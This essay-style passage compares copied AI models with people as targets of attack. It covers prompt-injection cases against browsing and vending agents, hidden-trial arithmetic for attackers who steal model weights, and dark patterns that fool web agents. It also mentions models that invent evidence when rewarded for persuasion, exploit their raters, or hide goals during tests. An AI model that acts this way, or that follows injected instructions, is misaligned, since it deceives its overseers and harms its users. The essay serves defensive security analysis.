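Optimising against a simulated listener can also reward inventing evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models on 1,121 games based on cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The models were supposed to choose from a fixed set of evidence, but were rewarded only for shifting the listener's belief. Training made them invent evidence more often. Invented evidence may work less well on a person who can check it.

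### Should these results cause concern?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) worked on both the brief-viewing experiment and the omelette experiment. In a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he argues that adversarial examples prove that one kind of neural system can be controlled very precisely. Because some of these inputs also affect people, he argues, the brain may have similar weaknesses, which more capable AI could learn to exploit. He points out that Twitter can hold his attention for two hours just by rearranging existing posts. He thinks he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, sound and text generated for his own brain.

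The measured effects are small. In the talk, Sohl-Dickstein puts the bias from the faintest changes at 2% to 3%. This bias appeared only when people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures with no other basis for choosing. The experiments measured responses within moments, so it is unknown whether any effect lasts.

It is also unclear whether the method can influence consequential judgements. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues share this concern but say the question remains open, because their experiments only made pictures seem more like a cat or another object. They add that even a weak effect could matter if the method were applied automatically to a whole population. A two-percentage-point shift in a million evenly balanced choices would change 20,000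 of them, but few real decisions are that evenly balanced.

The robust networks are better evidence for Sohl-Dickstein's view. A search on an ordinary network had no targeted effect on people, but a similar search on a robust one succeeded 60% of the time. A weak effect may therefore mean only that the surrogate was poor, and Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds. But they allowed fairly large changes to the pictures, and surrogates for beliefs and decisions may not improve in the same way. Even with a vast record of real behaviour to learn from, Meta gained only 6.7% in clicks.

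Sohl-Dickstein fears content made for one particular brain, which these experiments hardly tested. The picture experiments used the same images for everyone, and Meta's reward model was trained on the combined clicks of many users. Dezfouli and colleagues came closest, because their adversary adjusted to each person's choices during the game, but it only had to predict which of two squares that person would pick next.

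## Comparing copied models with people as targets

An attacker who wants a company to make a fraudulent payment could deceive the employee who approves payments or take control of the AI assistant that prepares them. This table compares the two targets, assuming the attacker has an exact copy of the assistant's model.

| | Copied model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | Every activation and gradient | Outward behaviour, or at best a coarse brain scan |
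| Number of trials | Thousands or more, in private | Usually a few, all visible to the target |
| Ability to reset | Complete, before every trial | None |
| Sameness across instances | Identical weights in every instance | Everyone is different |
| Memory of past attempts | None in the copy | People remember, and warn each other |
| Accountability afterwards | Falls on the operator | The person may lose a job or face prosecution, and can testify |
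| Speed of repair | One update reaches every instance | Slow, one person at a time |

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. In *The Adversarial Mind*, from the Cognitive Revolution podcast, host Nathan Labenz describes research that used brain scans to reconstruct what people were looking at. Each point in those scans covered a region about the size of a grain of rice, containing huge numbers of cells. An attacker with a model's weights, by contrast, can read every activation exactly and calculate how it would change with a different input. The nearest substitute for that access to a person is a surrogate model trained on human behaviour, which researchers have used to steer simple choices in the laboratory.

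Each attempt on a person also changes that person. Someone who rejects a suspicious call today will probably be warier tomorrow, but a copied model's weights are the same on the thousandth trial as on the first. The deployed model often starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the operator has to notice repeated attempts. Labenz suggests that long-term memory, which some researchers are trying to add to language models, might help a model avoid falling for the same trick twice. But that memory could only store attempts made on the deployed model, not trials on a copy.

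The threat of punishment discourages employees from knowingly helping an attacker. It gives less protection against deception, because an employee who is tricked into making a payment believes it is legitimate. A model has no job to lose, so responsibility falls on the company that runs it. An employee can also describe the caller to the police after a failed attempt, while a failed attack on a copied model leaves no evidence outside the attacker's own computers.

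Models are much quicker to update than people. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to find prompt injections against the agent in the company's Atlas browser. One attack was an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks it found and sent a new version to all Atlas users. No company can retrain its whole workforce that way, and phishing training for hospital employees barely helped. But a fast update may not be effective, since new attacks have broken most published defences.

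### One input, many instances

Suppose 1,000 employees each have an independent 5% chance of falling for an email. On average, 50 of them will, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. Now suppose 1,000 assistants run the same model, and the attacker has an input with a 5% chance of working on that model. If the assistants all respond alike, the average is also 50 failures, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 95% chance that none do.

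An attacker who needed just one victim and couldn't test the input first would do better to target the employees. But with a copy of the model, the attacker can test the input and send it only if it works.

Shared weaknesses also make double-checking less useful. If two reviewers each miss a fraud with probability p, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance that both miss it is

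P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses a fraud 5% of the time, two independent reviewers both miss it 0.25% of the time. This rises to 2.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, points out on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that organisations already allow for human error, for example by having a second programmer approve new code. This works less well if two instances of the same model write and review the code, because a hidden instruction that reaches both may fool both.

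Real cases fall between these extremes. Instances of a model differ in their system prompts, documents and random sampling, so an input may work on only some of them. People share habits and worries, so some phishing stories in the hospital study worked far better than others, though even the most effective one failed on more than two-thirds of the employees.

### The arithmetic of hidden trials

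If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes one visible attempt on a person succeeds 1% of the time. Someone with a copy can make n attempts in private, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each attempt:

| Hidden trials | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 400 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

The attacker then delivers only the input that worked. Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula to show that 90 tries can raise the chance of success from 1% to about 60% without any improvement in the attack. The formula would also apply to 1,000 attempts on a person, but the person would notice long before the last one.

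The calculation assumes the tries are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* notes that N tries count as N only if they are genuinely different. If the copy always picks the most likely token, sending it the same prompt 1,000 times amounts to one try. Nguyen and colleagues add that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt or requests that vary in difficulty. Suppose one goal in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the other nine are impossible. The average is still 1%, but 1,000 tries will achieve only a tenth of the goals. The steps of a gradient search aren't independent either, but this helps the attacker because each step builds on the last.

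The calculation also assumes full transfer, meaning that whatever works on the copy works on the target. If an input found on the copy has a probability t of working on the target, the attacker's overall chance is

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × t

With 1,000 trials and t at 20%, this is about 20%, which is still 20 times the chance that a single untested attempt works. With enough trials, a hidden search is worthwhile whenever t is larger than p.

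Attacks can fail to transfer even between identical models. If a 1% success rate means that one input in 100 works every time, the attacker can find that input on the copy and rely on it against the target. If it means that every input works at random 1% of the time, an input that succeeded on the copy still has only a 1% chance of working on the target. Successful prompts from best-of-N sampling fell between these cases, working again only about 20% of the time. With a copy, the attacker can rerun a promising input many times to see how reliably it works.

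OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives a working example of private rehearsal. OpenAI trained a model, GPT‑Red, to attack other models and tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT‑Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one, watching which tools the agent used. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. GPT‑Red did this without complete knowledge of the underlying model or the software around it, so an attacker may not need an exact copy.

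### The case that copied models are much easier to subvert

This view combines two claims: each attempt is more likely to succeed against a model than against a person, and a copy gives the attacker far more attempts. Carlini makes the first claim about images. He says it takes perhaps 1,000 queries to construct an image that fools a neural network, and he doubts that the same attack with 1,000 images would fool him. He suggests this is partly because people use context. If he has seen an animal walk into the room looking and behaving like a cat, he will still call it a cat when a later glimpse looks wrong.

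In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) compared how people and web-browsing AI agents respond to dark patterns, which are deceptive designs that steer users into something they don't want, such as a preselected expensive delivery option. They built 600 tasks on artificial websites and took 100 from real ones. The table shows how often the designs worked on six agents and on people. The last three rows break down the results for the artificial sites.

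| Test | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial websites | 60% to 79% | 31% |
| Real websites | 55% to 71% | 33% |
| False signs of popularity | 60% to 94% | 18% |
| Obstacles in the way of the user's choice | 86% to 100% | 44% |
| Hidden extras | 50% to 86% | 55% |

On versions of the artificial sites without the deceptive designs, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never took the unwanted action, so general incompetence doesn't explain their failures. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible to the designs.

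The artificial sites may have put the agents at a disadvantage. The team tested each design on an agent and used the result to make the next version harder, but did nothing equivalent with people. However, they did this for only one round, and the gap was also large on the real websites, whose designers presumably had human customers in mind.

*SusBench* (2025) found no such gap. It added deceptive designs to 55 real websites, and 29 people and five agents avoided these designs at similar rates. The people were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so they may have been better than average at spotting tricks. Twenty-five of the 29 believed the designs were part of the original sites, which suggests the test was realistic. Both studies used models from 2025, and developers have since trained newer ones against many more attacks.

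Phishing figures are even harder to compare. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites failure rates of about 9% to 20% for people in controlled simulations, and reports that AI email agents can fail more than 97% of the time when their system prompts are optimised to make them fail. The people were not put at a similar disadvantage.

The evidence that models fail more often than people at the first attempt is mixed, but having a copy of the model helps an attacker either way. If a person and a model each had a 1% chance of falling for an untested input, the attacker could still raise the model's chance to nearly 100% by using the copy to search for an input that works.

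### The case that people may be equally fragile

People may seem robust only because they have never faced an optimised attack. Nobody has run a gradient search on a human brain, and Carlini accepts that fooling people might be very easy if someone could. Similarly, the language model Vicuna largely resisted text attacks until GCG, a gradient-based attack, appeared in 2023. Every search for attacks on people so far may be as weak as the text attacks that preceded GCG.

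One reply to Carl Shulman, an AI researcher who is fairly optimistic about controlling AI, is that humans also respond in "crazy ways" to many kinds of input. People become addicted, believe absurd conspiracy theories, and reject obvious truths that would lower their standing with their friends. Another point in the reply is that a search for such inputs is already under way. Developers reward AI systems for answers that human evaluators rate highly, and a sufficiently capable system could learn to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses without anyone intending it. This process requires a very large number of ratings but no access to the brain.

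Fraudsters, advertisers and propagandists, however, have long searched for ways to influence people, with a lot of money at stake. They have found tricks that work on some people, but no known trick reliably makes almost anyone do almost anything. This is real evidence that people are robust, though the searches are slow and noisy, and every failure may alert the target. The experiments with surrogates don't settle how robust people are either. Most of the effects on people were small, but adversarially trained networks produced much larger ones.

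### A copied human mind

A thought experiment can separate how robust people are from how hard it is to search for their weaknesses. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would scan a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy of such minds, in which workers copy themselves for short tasks.

Suppose a thief steals an emulation of the employee who approves payments. They start a copy, make a fraudulent phone call to it, and see whether it approves the transfer. If it refuses, they restore the saved state and try a different story. A thousand ten-minute calls would take about a week on one machine running at human speed, or ten minutes on a thousand machines. If each story had an independent 1% chance of working, the thief would almost certainly find one that did, and could then call the real employee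 and use it.

Most of the differences in the table disappear if the target is a stolen emulation of a person. The emulation doesn't remember the failed calls and can't warn anyone about them. The thief could also record the activity of every simulated cell, though whether they could compute useful gradients would depend on how the emulation worked. Someone who could only question the emulation might train an imitation on its answers, as attackers can with a closed language model.

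The attack would transfer imperfectly because the real employee may have changed since the scan. They may have taken a security course, or may just be in a more suspicious mood. The thief would also need a strategy that copes with different replies during the phone call. Finding one is more like the attack on the Go program KataGo, in which an adversary learned to steer whole games against a frozen opponent, than like searching for a fixed string of tokens.

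Much of people's safety therefore comes from being impossible to copy, and an emulated employee would lose that protection. But the thought experiment doesn't show that people are as fragile as models, because the 1% figure is an assumption. If only one story in a billion could persuade this employee to ignore the company's rules, 1,000 random trials would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A guided search might do better, but nobody knows by how much. Even if emulations existed, testing this might be unethical, because an emulation might be conscious and the test would involve deceiving it repeatedly.

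Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the risks of brain emulation to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think open development would make the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour the first view. The same question arises for AI models, because an emulated employee, like a language model, would be only as secure against theft as the computer that stores it.

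### The case that access favours the owner

The developer of a model can also copy, reset and search it before anyone else has it. In the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman argues that this gives people powers over AI that they have never had over each other. He is mainly concerned with a model that hides hostile goals of its own, but a developer can use the same powers to defend against inputs made by outsiders.

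Developers can deliberately create situations in which a model might misbehave, and train it on the results. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objects that a communist spy in the Manhattan Project could have done good research while passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Shulman calls the comparison "drastically disanalogous". The spy's supervisors could praise the work, but they couldn't re-engineer the spy's brain a little after each action to make helpful behaviour more likely, as training does to a model. A conspiracy among AI systems would have to survive this constant adjustment, which no human conspiracy has faced.

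Shulman also describes a way to deal with a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. If the developer can find the internal activity that represents "this situation is real", they can switch it on artificially and see whether the model misbehaves. The developer can also know that an attack succeeded without understanding how it worked. For example, they could train a model to break into an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, and the banana's appearance would show that the break-in had worked.

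OpenAI's recent results are the best evidence for this view. Its post on Atlas lists white-box access to its models, knowledge of its own defences, and computing power as advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6, and training GPT‑Red took about as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections succeed against one version, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability. A type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT‑5.1 now works less than 10% of the time.

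If a copied model fails 0.05% of the time, the formula for hidden trials gives a thief a 39% chance of finding a working input in 1,000 independent tries and a 99.3% chance in 10,000. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.05% therefore means the thief needs about 20 times as many tries, which is a modest obstacle when they are private and cheap to run. The thief's true chances could be lower or higher. OpenAI averaged the failure rate over many scenarios, so failures may be concentrated in a few of them and rarer in the rest. But GPT‑5.6 had trained on GPT‑Red's attacks, and a different attacker might succeed more often.

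Stealing a model also gives the thief part of the owner's advantage. OpenAI's attacker could read its target's full reasoning, which ordinary users can't see but a thief with the weights can. The owner still knows more about the defences, usually has more computing power, and can change the deployed model after the theft. Shulman concedes that computer security is much worse than physical security, which makes theft more likely.

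There may also be too many weaknesses to train away. Carlini and Labenz discuss a study in which researchers repeatedly attacked a detector that monitors a model's activations, then retrained the detector on the successful attacks. Attacks still succeeded after 70 rounds. Carlini wasn't surprised, because earlier researchers had done something similar with an image classifier. Each time they found a direction in which changing the picture fooled the classifier, they ruled it out and searched for another at right angles to it. They found tens of these directions. An input with thousands of adjustable values has thousands of directions at right angles to one another, so defending against a few may leave many others to exploit. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

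### What evidence would separate these views

Testing people and models on the same inputs can show which fails more often at the first attempt. *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* did this and got different results, perhaps because of how they chose their designs and participants. A fairer test would tune one set of designs against people and another against agents, for the same number of rounds, and then try both sets on both groups. If the agents still failed far more often, the gap would be harder to attribute to a lack of tuning against people.

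If people have hidden weaknesses, messages optimised against better surrogates should affect them more strongly. To test this, researchers could build a series of increasingly accurate models of human decisions, optimise messages against each one, and measure how often real people change a decision that matters to them. If the effect kept growing as the surrogates improved, people would look much more fragile than they do now. If it levelled off at a low rate even with very accurate surrogates, that would be good evidence that people are robust.

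To test the owner's advantage, a developer could finish hardening a model and then give its weights to outsiders who have a new attack method and plenty of computing power. The developer would then compare the computation the outsiders needed to find an input that works reliably with the computation used for hardening. By this measure, attackers had the advantage in the experiments on text classifiers. The owner would be in a much stronger position if doubling the computation used to harden a leading chatbot forced attackers to use ten times as much.

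These tests should also allow the attacker only one attempt on the real target. Most published success rates count a target as beaten if any of many attempts works, which suits an attacker who can keep trying. To measure how much a copy helps, researchers would let one group search for attacks in private on a copy and give another group no copy, then let each group send a single input to the deployed system. They could run a similar test on people by letting one group rehearse on simulations of particular volunteers before making one call to each.
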